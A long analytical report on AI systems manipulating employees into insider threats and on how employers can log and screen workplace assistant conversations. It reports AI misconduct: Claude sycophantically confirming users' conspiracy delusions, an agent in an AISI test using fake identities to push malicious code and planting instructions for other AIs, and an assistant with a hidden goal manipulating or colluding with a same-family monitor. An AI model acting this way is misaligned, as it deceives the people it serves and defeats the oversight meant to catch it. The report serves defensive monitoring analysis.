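The second study tested eight strategies, including commitment escalation, which resembles the growing requests to Owen. Commitment escalation raised signing by 20.6 points, but two other strategies raised it more, and all eight had effects between 16.2 and 23.7 points. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that growing requests are unusually effective.

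None of these experiments measured recruitment. The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger for a few minutes. They did not risk losing a job or going to prison, and signing a petition required only an email address. The researchers had also given the models their goal, so the results show what AI can do when instructed to persuade, but are little evidence of how often a misaligned system would try.

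The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of one model's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 comparison with experts, the effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that lasted at least 14 days. Two weeks might be long enough for an employee to make one bad decision, but keeping that employee as a long-term agent would presumably take more conversations.

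### What 1.5 million Claude conversations contained

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from ordinary use. The study, led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, analysed 1.5 million conversations from the company's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looked for what it calls disempowerment: people forming false beliefs, making judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's.

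About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the person's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the person showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable person, such as someone in an acute personal crisis. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

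Claude most often distorted users' view of reality by agreeing too readily. Users typically asked Claude to confirm a belief, Claude did, and they built on the answer. In one group of conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that colleagues, relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". An employee who left such a conversation convinced that her colleagues were persecuting her might become a security risk without anyone intending it. She also might not complain, since in separate feedback data, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort reality more favorably than average.

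These rates can't be used to estimate how often recruitment occurs, because the same data could contain no cases of it. Sharma and colleagues looked for harm to the user's judgement, whether or not it threatened an employer. They used conversations from consumer accounts and examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person over several weeks. Their first filter also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so it would have excluded an employee openly planning a theft.

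### Whether an AI has recruited anyone

There appears to be no public case of an AI recruiting an employee to betray an employer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes the closest documented attempt, which took place during tests in July 2026. An AI agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code, and a human reviewer refused. The agent was trying to deceive the maintainer rather than recruit an accomplice, and the testers had given it internet access and switched off some safety filters.

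A lawsuit against Google makes the most serious allegation that a chatbot directed someone's actions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), the family of Jonathan Gavalas alleges that he began using Gemini for help with writing and within two months had become an "armed operative in an imagined war". He allegedly went to the area around Miami's airport in tactical gear, believing the AI was conscious and trapped in a warehouse there (Fortune, 2026). He later killed himself. Google responded that Gemini had made clear to him that it was an AI. The allegations are unproven and don't involve access to an employer's systems.

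Experts disagree about how likely such persuasion is. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers about five scenarios, including one in which an AI persuades a lead security engineer to help steal an AI company's model. Some thought an emotional bond with the AI could be quite effective in persuading the engineer, and others didn't. RAND, a US research organisation, studied a related danger, delusions linked to chatbot use. According to HSToday's summary, *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, RAND considered near-term effects on key national-security roles unlikely and was more concerned about deliberate manipulation and future systems.

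### Objections to relying on the log

A persuader could spread its influence over dozens of sessions, none of which would look alarming on its own. There is little research on this, but *Talk2AI* (2026), which followed 770 Italian adults through four rounds of persuasive conversations, is one of the few datasets that could help. A program could link each person's sessions and review the assistant's turns as a series. The fading seen in the experiments may help, since a persuader that has to keep renewing its influence leaves more text to find. But the program would have to keep months of everyone's conversations, including Dana's, to catch a slow approach to Owen.

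The persuasion may also happen in a companion app on the employee's own phone, which the employer's log doesn't cover. Relationship conversations had the highest rates in the Claude study, so this gap may be serious, and better screening can't fix it. Security offices can ask employees about their AI use instead of recording it, and some apparently do. A lawyer who represents people with security clearances writes in ClearanceJobs that questions about AI use already come up in intelligence-community cases. Logging workplace assistants protects mainly against the assistants the employer supplies, which is still useful because the employer can switch them off.

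The model reviewing the log may also share the assistant's fault. If training gave the assistant a hidden goal, a reviewing model from the same family might have the same goal, or might judge the messages acceptable. Anthropic's study used Claude to rate Claude. The comparison with human ratings is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but it wasn't designed to detect a reviewer deliberately concealing the assistant's behavior. The problem is smaller if an outsider has altered the assistant's instructions, since the reviewing model would have different ones.

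An employer can reduce the risk by using a reviewing model from another developer, though the two models may still miss the same things. People can also read a random sample of the conversations that the reviewing model didn't flag, and simple text rules can flag requests such as "don't tell your manager" without depending on a model's judgement. The assistant could still write text meant to manipulate the reviewing model. In the incident that AISI investigated, an agent planted instructions for other AI systems to pick up.

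Finally, a deceived employee may show no grievance or debt. The Miami Herald reports that Gavalas was facing a divorce, a domestic-violence charge and an unpaid mortgage, all of which would count as ordinary risk indicators. Owen has no such troubles, so a program that searched only for unhappy employees would miss him. This is a reason to screen the assistant's messages rather than search employees' messages for distress. The assistant's request to hide the access change would look just as suspicious whether or not the employee receiving it was in debt or unhappy.

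## Where conversations with workplace assistants can be recorded

An employer needs a copy of a conversation to screen it, even if it screens only the assistant's replies. Suppose Dana attaches a test report and asks the company's assistant to shorten the report. Her request travels from her laptop across the company's network, sometimes through a company server, to a model on the provider's servers, and the answer returns by the same route. The employer could copy the conversation at any of these stages, but each copy would leave something out.

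### On the laptop and the network

UAM software on the laptop captures keystrokes and the screen, so it is the most likely of all the methods to catch a sentence that Dana types and then deletes before sending. The insider-threat team normally controls these recordings, and the employer decides how long to keep them. They can be awkward to search, though. A keystroke log may show only that Dana pasted something, and the assistant's answer may survive as a few screenshots of the parts she had scrolled to.

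Some assistants can also send reports to the employer from the device. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, explains that Claude apps can do this through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for reporting how software is running. Claude Code, a programming assistant, includes prompts only if the engineering team opts in. Cowork, which carries out longer office tasks, leaves out prompts and answers by default, but some older versions send them unless an administrator has restricted the reports to metadata. An employer using one of those versions could therefore collect this text unintentionally.

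Recording on the laptop misses activity elsewhere. Dana could open the same enterprise account on her phone, and some AI tasks run entirely in the provider's cloud. The software company Speakeasy notes in *OpenAI Compliance Logs* that web tasks in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, send no reports from the device.

A company can also record conversations in the browser or on the network. A browser extension can read what Dana types into a web page and what the page shows in reply. A proxy, a server that the company's web traffic passes through, can read the same text if it decrypts the traffic. Both can capture conversations in personal accounts that staff open on a work computer. The extension misses anything Dana types in a browser where it isn't installed, and the proxy misses traffic sent over a connection that bypasses it.

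Microsoft's compliance suite, Purview, can monitor outside AI services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Microsoft charges for each audit record and keeps the records for 180 days. It retains prompts and answers from these services only if the employer has set a collection policy to capture content. A company that had turned on auditing but not content capture would know that an employee used DeepSeek on Tuesday, but not what she asked it.

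### Through a company gateway

A gateway is a server that the company puts between its staff and the model. It forwards their prompts and returns the answers, so it can record both sides of every conversation without software on their laptops. It misses only the assistants that staff reach some other way.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to federal agencies, runs a gateway called USAi. In a privacy assessment of its own staff's use of the system, GSA (2026) says it keeps raw prompts and answers for 30 days, for uses such as troubleshooting and security monitoring. It also keeps redacted versions for analysis and product improvement. Support staff can see limited parts of conversations when they investigate a fault, and security staff can see audit logs. Employees can't opt out of the audit logging.

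GSA writes that USAi is "not deployed as an employee surveillance tool", and its rules partly support this. GSA does not regularly look up personal information in the system by name, and any other system that takes in the raw conversations, such as an insider-threat hub, would need its own privacy review. But GSA also lists "mission creep" among the risks, and if the rules changed, an analyst could read 30 days of stored text.

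Other agencies that use USAi set their own rules. Under GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, each agency's administrators can access their agency's logs for a limited period and may use them for the agency's own purposes. The policy also states that the companies supplying the models have no access to prompts. However, the June assessment lists "AI service providers" as receiving prompts to process under contract, so it isn't clear how far that assurance extends.

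### At the provider

A company can get some of the benefits of a gateway without routing its employees' traffic through one. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* describes a service for Claude Enterprise customers. Each time an employee submits a prompt, Anthropic sends the text of the whole conversation to a server run by the employer or its security vendor, and waits for that server to allow or refuse the request. Most customers use this to block restricted material, but Anthropic also suggests allowing every request and using the server as an archive.

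The server receives text extracted from attachments but never the images or original files, so it couldn't read a screenshot of a test report. If the server doesn't reply in time (five seconds by default), the employer's settings determine whether Claude refuses the prompt or answers it without inspection.

The archive can also miss the assistant's last answer, because Anthropic sends the conversation before the model replies. An answer reaches the archive only with the employee's next message. Suppose Owen's compromised assistant ran on Claude, and its last message told him to leave a change out of the access register. If Owen did so without replying, the most important evidence for the program would never reach the archive.

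The compliance export avoids that problem. The provider usually stores Dana's conversations so that she can return to them, and the export lets her employer retrieve them. Because the copy comes from the provider's servers, it can include conversations Dana has on her phone or at home, if she is signed in to her enterprise account. But the employer depends on the provider's rules about which products the export covers and how long the text is kept.

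| Recording point | What it captures | Who can read it | How long it lasts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device agent | Keystrokes, screens and files, including unsent text | Insider-threat or security team | As long as the employer chooses | Phones, other computers, tasks in the cloud |
| Browser extension or proxy | Prompts and answers on the web, or metadata alone | Security or compliance staff | 180 days for Microsoft's audit records of outside services; text follows the employer's policy | Other browsers and connections; text, unless the employer turns on capture |
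| Company gateway | Both sides of everything sent through it | Administrators; support and security staff in part | 30 days for raw text at GSA | Assistants that staff reach another way |
| Provider's hook | The conversation so far, before each answer | Whoever runs the employer's server | As long as the employer chooses | The latest answer, images, prompts let through during a fault |
| Compliance export | Stored conversations and activity records | Anyone holding a key with the right permission | From 30 days to indefinitely, depending on the product and settings | Products outside its coverage, expired text and, with some providers, deleted text |

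### Why metadata and text answer different questions

An invented conversation shows the difference. The audit metadata below uses the kinds of fields Microsoft lists for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Microsoft office programs.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 21:47 |
| User | Dana's work address |
| Application | Copilot in Word |
| Files read | Three from the radar project, one with the label "Restricted" |
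| Messages | Identifiers for one prompt and one answer |

The conversation log for the same minute contains Dana's request: "Turn these into one page for Thursday's design review, and leave out the supplier prices." The log then shows a one-page summary, with a note from the assistant that two of the test dates don't match.

An analyst with only the metadata would see an engineer using a restricted file late in the evening, which many programs would treat as a risk indicator. The text shows an ordinary reason for this, but the metadata could have been the same if Dana had asked which of the three files a competitor would pay most for.

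The text also doesn't show which files Dana meant by "these"; only the metadata identifies them. Metadata is also better for comparing people. An analyst could list everyone whose assistant had read the restricted file since June, much as investigators narrowed down the suspects in the Brinksman case. A program could therefore start with metadata and have analysts read the text only when they need to know what someone was trying to do. If the assistant tried to manipulate someone like Owen, though, the metadata would show little more than that he often asks for help with scripts.

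### ChatGPT Enterprise

OpenAI has let employers export ChatGPT Enterprise conversations since July 2024, when it announced the feature in *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*. In December 2025 it added a log platform, which supplies records within minutes as files that nobody can alter.

Messages form their own category in these logs, separate from logins and administrative changes. According to OpenAI, a workspace administrator can give a security tool access to the login records, but only a workspace owner can give it access to messages. The message logs include locked chats, so an employer could read a chat even if an employee had locked it with a PIN to keep out colleagues who borrowed their laptop.

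The log platform keeps data for 30 days, so an employer that wants a longer history has to download the logs continuously. OpenAI saves the chats themselves in the employee's account indefinitely by default, and an owner who sets a limit can't make it shorter than 90 days. But on 5 June 2026, OpenAI removed the older method for retrieving chats, so an employer that hadn't been downloading logs might struggle to export a conversation from two months ago, even if Dana could still open it herself.

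The change of route could also have stopped some companies from collecting messages without their noticing. OpenAI lists more than a dozen partner companies whose tools can collect its logs, but it lists only one, the legal-software firm Relativity, as supporting the new message logs. A company using another partner's tool could still be receiving login records every day and assume that the messages were arriving too.

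OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* notifies employees that their administrator may be able to access, export, audit, retain and delete their prompts, files, outputs and chat history, along with records of their activity. A personal account stays separate even if the employee switches between the two in the same app. However, an account that an employee manages herself can later come under the employer's control, for example if she opened it with her work email address and the company then claims its email domain. The administrator may then gain access to the account's data, which an employee who had used it for private matters might not expect.

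### Claude Enterprise

Anthropic records users' actions separately from the text of their chats. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, an activity feed lists events such as logins, new chats and file uploads within a minute of their happening, and Anthropic keeps these events for six years. A sample event in Anthropic's *Compliance API* includes the time, the user's email address, IP address and browser, and an identifier for the chat, but not the prompt or answer.

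The employer needs a more powerful key to read the text, and only an owner can create one. Anthropic keeps chats indefinitely by default, and the shortest limit an employer can set is 30 days, but employees can delete their own chats sooner. If Dana deleted a chat the night before she resigned, the export would still list the chat and the time she deleted it, but her employer could not recover the content. Anthropic advises employers to copy anything they need to keep while it is still available.

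The employer also has to switch recording on early, because Anthropic does not add earlier events to the activity feed. It captures transcripts of sessions on employees' machines, such as those in Claude Code, only while the setting is on. Claude stores ordinary chats regardless of the setting, so an employer can presumably still retrieve old ones that nobody has deleted. If an owner switches recording off, the feed shows that change and then almost nothing until someone switches it back on. An insider with an owner's powers could therefore create a gap in the record, but could not easily hide when it began.

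The export now also covers Cowork, Claude Code, the Claude add-ins for Microsoft and Google office programs, and the Chrome extension. It excludes Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, and those that a company runs through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platform. It also contains no text from software that calls Claude directly with an API key. If Dana's company had built its own assistant that way, it would need its own gateway or logs to record those conversations.

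Even the sessions that the export covers are incomplete. Anthropic replaces images and PDFs in sessions on employees' machines with placeholders, and shortens long tool results unless the employer asks for more. Transcripts also omit the model's reasoning before it answers, so a reviewer trying to establish whether Claude had manipulated Owen could read its messages but not this reasoning.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

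If an organisation has auditing enabled, Microsoft creates an audit record whenever someone uses Copilot. Besides the fields in Dana's example, the record can flag a prompt that looked like an attempt to get round Copilot's rules, or a file in which Copilot detected planted instructions. The second flag could help when an attacker tries to compromise the assistant through a document. In August 2025, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* confirmed that Microsoft had fixed a gap in these records that a user had reported.

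The audit record doesn't include the text of prompts or answers. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a guide on Microsoft's security blog, explains that the text is stored in a hidden folder in the employee's own mailbox. Compliance staff search it with eDiscovery software, which lawyers use to collect documents for court cases. The employee can't browse the folder, and Microsoft didn't design it for administrators to open directly.

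Employees have less power to erase these conversations than they do in Claude. In one of Microsoft's examples, an employer retains messages for 30 days and an employee deletes a prompt after ten. Compliance staff can still find it until the 30 days are up, and usually for a few days more. Even if an employer sets messages to be deleted after one day, removing them can take up to 16 days. When an employee leaves, Microsoft keeps any messages under a retention rule in an inactive mailbox, where investigators can still search them.

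By default, a keyword search returns only the messages that contain the keyword, so an analyst might find Dana's question without Copilot's reply and be misled. An optional setting adds the rest of the exchange from the 12 hours before and after each match.

Copilot saves facts about a user, called memories, for later conversations. Retention policies and legal holds, which are orders to preserve data for a case, don't apply to these memories, and deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories that came from it. If Copilot had saved a note about Dana's mortgage, compliance staff could find it in her mailbox even after the conversation was deleted.

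### Google Gemini

Google handles Gemini conversations through Vault, its tool for keeping and searching company data. Google first let administrators search prompts and answers by user and date and export the results (Google, 2025). One search can cover a unit of up to 5,000 people, so a tool for lawsuits could easily be used to search more widely for insiders. In June 2026, Google added retention rules and legal holds (Google, 2026).

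Google Vault lets an employer keep employees' Gemini conversations for one to 36,500 days, or indefinitely. Google's *Retain Gemini app messages with Vault* states that these retention rules override the employee's own settings, so the employer still has a conversation after the employee deletes it. A new rule can take up to 24 hours to start working, and Vault does not keep messages that employees delete in the meantime. Android Authority's *Google just made it harder to ditch the Gemini paper trail* reports that administrators can now disable both deletion and temporary chats.

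The retention rules apply to the Gemini app on the web and on phones. Google doesn't retain requests made to Gemini inside Gmail and Docs the same way. If Dana asked for her summary in the Gemini app, Vault could keep the exchange, but if she used "Help me write" in a document, her employer might have only the document.

### GenAI.mil

The public documents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, give much less detail. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) allows Marines, civilian staff and contractors to use the portal on government equipment. It mentions that users can keep chat histories but gives no retention period for logs. According to Joint Base San Antonio, users need a common access card, the military's identity card, so the Pentagon could presumably link each conversation to a named person.

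An earlier Air Force chatbot gives some idea of what to expect. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) told users that the system logged and audited all their interactions. To log in, they had to accept a notice that their communications were not private and that the government could monitor them for purposes including counterintelligence. The FAQ also describes uploaded files as private unless the user shares them, which can only mean private from other users.

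The notice makes an exception for privileged communications with lawyers, psychotherapists and clergy. The exception probably wouldn't cover an airman who told the chatbot about his debts, since the chatbot is none of these. It could apply if he used the chatbot to draft a letter to his lawyer, but an analyst might not discover that until she had opened the conversation.

### Keeping a second copy

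Insiders often go unnoticed for longer than a provider keeps its logs. Jack Teixeira's leaks, for example, went on for months, and a 30-day log would have covered only the end of them. An employer that wants logs for investigations will therefore probably copy them into its own archive, where it sets the retention period and employees can't delete anything.

Such an archive would be valuable to a spy because it would hold years of pasted test results, draft contracts and remarks about mortgages. The people able to search it would also be insiders, as Nathan Laatsch was.

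Access to an export usually depends on a key, a long password that lets software retrieve the logs. An employer that sends its logs to outside security companies, some of which use them to give employees risk scores, may have several keys in use. OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* warns workspace owners that a new key can default to every available permission and no expiry date. An owner who accepted those defaults while setting up a tool to count logins could also give that tool access to every employee's conversations.

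## What workplace recording misses and how staff respond to it

An employer's archive can only hold conversations that staff have in the employer's AI accounts. Staff also talk to AI systems on accounts and devices that the employer doesn't run, and some will probably do so more often once they learn that an analyst may read what they type at work.

### The conversations an employer can't see

Dana might talk to an AI in five different settings in one week, and her employer's view of her would differ in each.

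| Where Dana talks to an AI | What her employer could have | Who else holds the text |
|---|---|---|
| Company assistant | The full conversation log | The provider |
| Her own account, on her office laptop | Keystrokes, screens or browser capture, if the employer uses such tools | The provider |
| Her own account, on her phone or home computer | Usually nothing | The provider |
| A companion app on her phone | Usually nothing | The company that runs the app |
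| A model running on her home computer | Nothing | Nobody |

The last row refers to models that anyone can download and run without an internet service. If Dana ran one on her office laptop, UAM software could record it like any other program. If she ran it at home, no provider would have a copy, and only Dana could review the conversation.

Recording has fewer gaps during the day at workplaces with classified systems, because they generally ban personal phones from secure rooms. The ban doesn't apply in the evening, when an employee is more likely to talk about a divorce or a debt.

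The gaps therefore affect evidence about employees' personal lives more than evidence that they shared company data. Dana's restricted test results are on the company's network, so if she pastes them into a chatbot, she will usually do it from a computer the company can monitor, but she can talk to a chatbot about her mortgage on any device. *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports a DuckDuckGo poll in which one in three AI users said they had told a chatbot secrets they had kept from people they trusted. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, and the poll doesn't show which accounts people used, but presumably few of them chose an account their employer administers.

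### How many workers use tools their employer doesn't run

The broadest figures come from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The survey began in November 2024 and covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Among employees who used AI at work, 70 per cent used free public tools, 18 per cent paid for public tools themselves, and 42 per cent used tools from their employer. People could give more than one answer, but 58 per cent did not mention an employer's tool, so logs of enterprise accounts would have contained nothing from them.

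Those answers are about two years old, and many employers have bought AI subscriptions since. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), a newer independent survey of over 2,000 Americans, found that people whose employer paid for their subscription were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free accounts. Buying subscriptions may therefore bring work conversations into accounts that the employer can record, although employers presumably also buy them for the people who need AI most.

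Employees with enterprise AI accounts may still use personal ones. According to Dynamic Business, the consultancy Gartner says 88 per cent of employees with enterprise AI also use personal tools for business tasks, often to save time. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study in which 40 per cent of companies had bought official subscriptions, while employees at over 90 per cent regularly used personal tools. The second figure is a share of companies, not of workers. The study was also small, with interviews at 52 organisations and answers from 153 senior leaders.

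Most other figures come from companies with something to sell. At the low end, the computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 staff at large employers and found that up to a third used AI without oversight from the IT department (HRD, *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*). The security vendor BlackFog surveyed 2,000 British and American staff and found that 49 per cent used unapproved tools (Williams, 2026, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*). At the high end, 76 per cent of the 1,020 workers surveyed by the careers site Resume Now had used AI tools they found themselves (HRD, *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*).

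Some of this spread comes from differences in the survey questions. A worker who found a tool herself and then got approval for it would count in Resume Now's figure but not in BlackFog's. A large minority of office workers, and perhaps most, seem to use AI for work in places their employer doesn't administer.

Harmonic Security, another vendor, measured use directly instead of asking about it. It analysed nearly two million minutes of AI sessions and classed 64.5 per cent of personal-account use as work, according to BriefGlance's *The Invisible AI Workforce* (2026). Software has to observe sessions to collect such data, so the figure probably reflects little of the use on phones and home computers.

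### How many hide it, and why

In the Melbourne survey, 57 per cent of employees who used AI at work said they had not been fully open about it. That figure includes people who passed off AI writing as their own, so some may have wanted credit for the work rather than to avoid security staff. About 48 per cent had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public tool. The survey was anonymous, but the researchers think people may have under-reported such behaviour.

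Managers often know that their staff use unapproved AI tools. In an August 2025 survey of 1,003 employed Americans by the news site Cybernews, 59 per cent used AI tools their employer had not approved. According to MarketingProfs, 57 per cent said their direct manager knew about such use and supported it.

Some workers hide their AI use. PagerDuty, a software vendor, found that 66 per cent of office workers had used AI for work when they thought the rules forbade it, and that some used personal devices to conceal it, according to TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*. A third of those who used AI for work would deliberately not tell a manager. Their reasons include overly strict or unclear rules and worry about what colleagues would think, according to Digital Today.

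Employees have some reason to worry about what colleagues will think of their AI use. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did judge AI users that way. An employee who hides her chatbot use may just not want to look lazy. Concealment would therefore be a poor risk indicator by itself, since a rule that flagged it could flag a large share of the staff.

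Banning AI doesn't appear to solve the problem either. In the Melbourne survey, 67 per cent of AI users at organisations that had banned generative AI reported breaking rules or uploading sensitive material, compared with 56 per cent where a policy guided its use and 33 per cent where there was no policy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to bans, because employees can't break a rule that doesn't exist, and employers may impose bans after finding a problem. Still, a ban gives the employer little protection if two-thirds of AI users report such behaviour anyway. It may also leave a monitoring program with fewer records, since employees have no enterprise accounts to log.

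### What consumer providers review

When Dana uses her own ChatGPT account, OpenAI holds the conversation and may examine it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how automated systems search users' text and behaviour for signs of rule-breaking. If the systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a fuller investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

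The process is similar to an insider-threat hub's, in which software flags activity and people then judge it. OpenAI has the whole conversation, which the employer lacks, but it doesn't have Dana's personnel file, travel reports or door-access records, so it would struggle to tell whether her question about competitors was part of her job.

When OpenAI first explained its monitoring, Gizmodo described a policy under which ChatGPT would steer people who wrote about hurting themselves towards help, while human reviewers could report people who planned to hurt others.

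A mass shooting in Canada showed why the threshold for reporting users to the police matters. Police said 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 without telling the police.

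OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had considered whether to report it. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

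Some staff may have disagreed at the time. Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the Canadian police. If that is right, the detection software and the first human review both worked, and the failure came in deciding whether to act.

By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can refer the case to police, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found the account under the new rules. That conclusion is easier to reach after an attack, and O'Leary doesn't estimate how many harmless users OpenAI would also refer under the looser criteria.

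OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations in which someone is fixated on violence.

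Rijo describes a case that OpenAI cited, in which a Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his young son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies the accusation and argues that OpenAI handed over his questions without ChatGPT's answers. An insider-threat program that kept only the employee's messages would be open to the same objection.

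### Why employers hear nothing

Under its April policy, OpenAI may warn the police, a teenage user's parents or, through a planned feature, a contact whom an adult user has chosen. The policy doesn't mention employers. OpenAI also says it handles most violations, including those that lead to bans, directly with the user.

Even if OpenAI wanted to warn employers, it often couldn't reliably tell where a user works. Its threshold for reporting also concerns violence, specifically imminent harm to others. An engineer who asked for help choosing designs to sell might lose her account for breaking the rules on illicit activity, but she wouldn't obviously meet that threshold.

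OpenAI looks for some activity that would interest a counterintelligence officer. In February 2026 it banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and described them in a public report, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Such a report may help a security team recognise a method, but the team won't learn from it that one of its own employees has been asking ChatGPT suspicious questions.

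Governments can demand user data through legal process, and they are doing so more often. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 for the previous six months, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of them. These requests can help investigators who already have a suspect, but they can't provide early warning because investigators have to know whose conversations to ask for.

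Even a government may be unable to get a user's chat history from an AI company. British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). A private employer would have even less chance of getting such records because it has no power to issue orders.

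British Columbia is suing OpenAI, arguing that it should have warned the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) analysed the complaint in September, when no court had yet applied such a duty to an AI company. A ruling for the province might make providers report more cases, but those reports would still naturally go to the police. An employer would learn of a case only if the police chose to tell it.

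### From a telling conversation to a response

Suppose an insider does say something to an AI that would alert a competent analyst. The program benefits only if the conversation takes place on a channel the employer records, the record survives until someone needs it, software flags it, and an analyst acts on the flag. If each share applies to the conversations that survived the previous step, the shares multiply:

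share that leads to action = share recorded × share retained × share flagged × share acted on

Nobody has measured these shares for AI conversations, so the numbers here are assumptions. Say that 30 per cent of telling conversations happen on recorded channels, the employer retains 90 per cent of those, software flags 80 per cent of what remains, and analysts act on half the flags. Then

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.108

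Of 100 conversations that suggest an insider threat, the employer records 30 and retains 27. Software flags about 22, and analysts act on about 11. The table shows how that final number changes if the employer improves only one step.

| Step | Assumed share | Result if the share rises by 10 points | Result if the step is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.3 | 0.144 | 0.360 |
| Retained | 0.9 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
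| Flagged | 0.8 | 0.122 | 0.135 |
| Acted on | 0.5 | 0.130 | 0.216 |

Coverage matters most because it starts lowest. Software that flagged every revealing conversation would raise the result only from about 11 per cent to 13.5 per cent, so an employer should be wary of a vendor who presents better detection as the solution. But coverage is also the hardest share to raise, since the employer can't record Dana's phone at home. The share of flags that analysts act on matters second most, and the employer has much more control over it. More recording wouldn't have changed the fact that some supervisors in Jack Teixeira's unit failed to pass on warnings the unit already had.

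The 30 per cent is also an average over very different kinds of conversation. If recorded channels capture 70 per cent of the restricted material that employees paste into chatbots, the result for pasting is about 25 per cent. If they capture only 10 per cent of confessions about debt or anger, the result for those is under 4 per cent. A compromised company assistant, like the one that deceived Owen, works entirely in the employer's own accounts, so if the employer logs them all, coverage is 100 per cent and the result rises to 36 per cent.

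An insider may have more than one revealing conversation. If there are five, each with an independent 10.8 per cent chance of leading to action, the chance that at least one does so is about 44 per cent. But someone who has one of these conversations on her own phone will probably have others there too. If 30 per cent of insiders had all five on recorded channels and the rest had none on them, the chance would be only 27 per cent, and more conversations could never raise it above 30 per cent.

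The calculation leaves out harmless conversations that software flags by mistake. It also treats coverage as fixed, although employees may change what they type and where they type it once they know they are being recorded.

### What people stop searching for and reading

The best-known evidence on this comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency could collect. The news changed people's beliefs about surveillance so quickly that researchers could compare their behaviour before and after it.

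Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, over 32 months. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent after June 2013, when the press revealed NSA surveillance of internet use, with the size of the drop depending on the method of comparison. The longer trend also went from rising to falling. Interest in terrorism varies with the news, so surveillance may not explain the whole drop, but the timing suggests it explains some of it.

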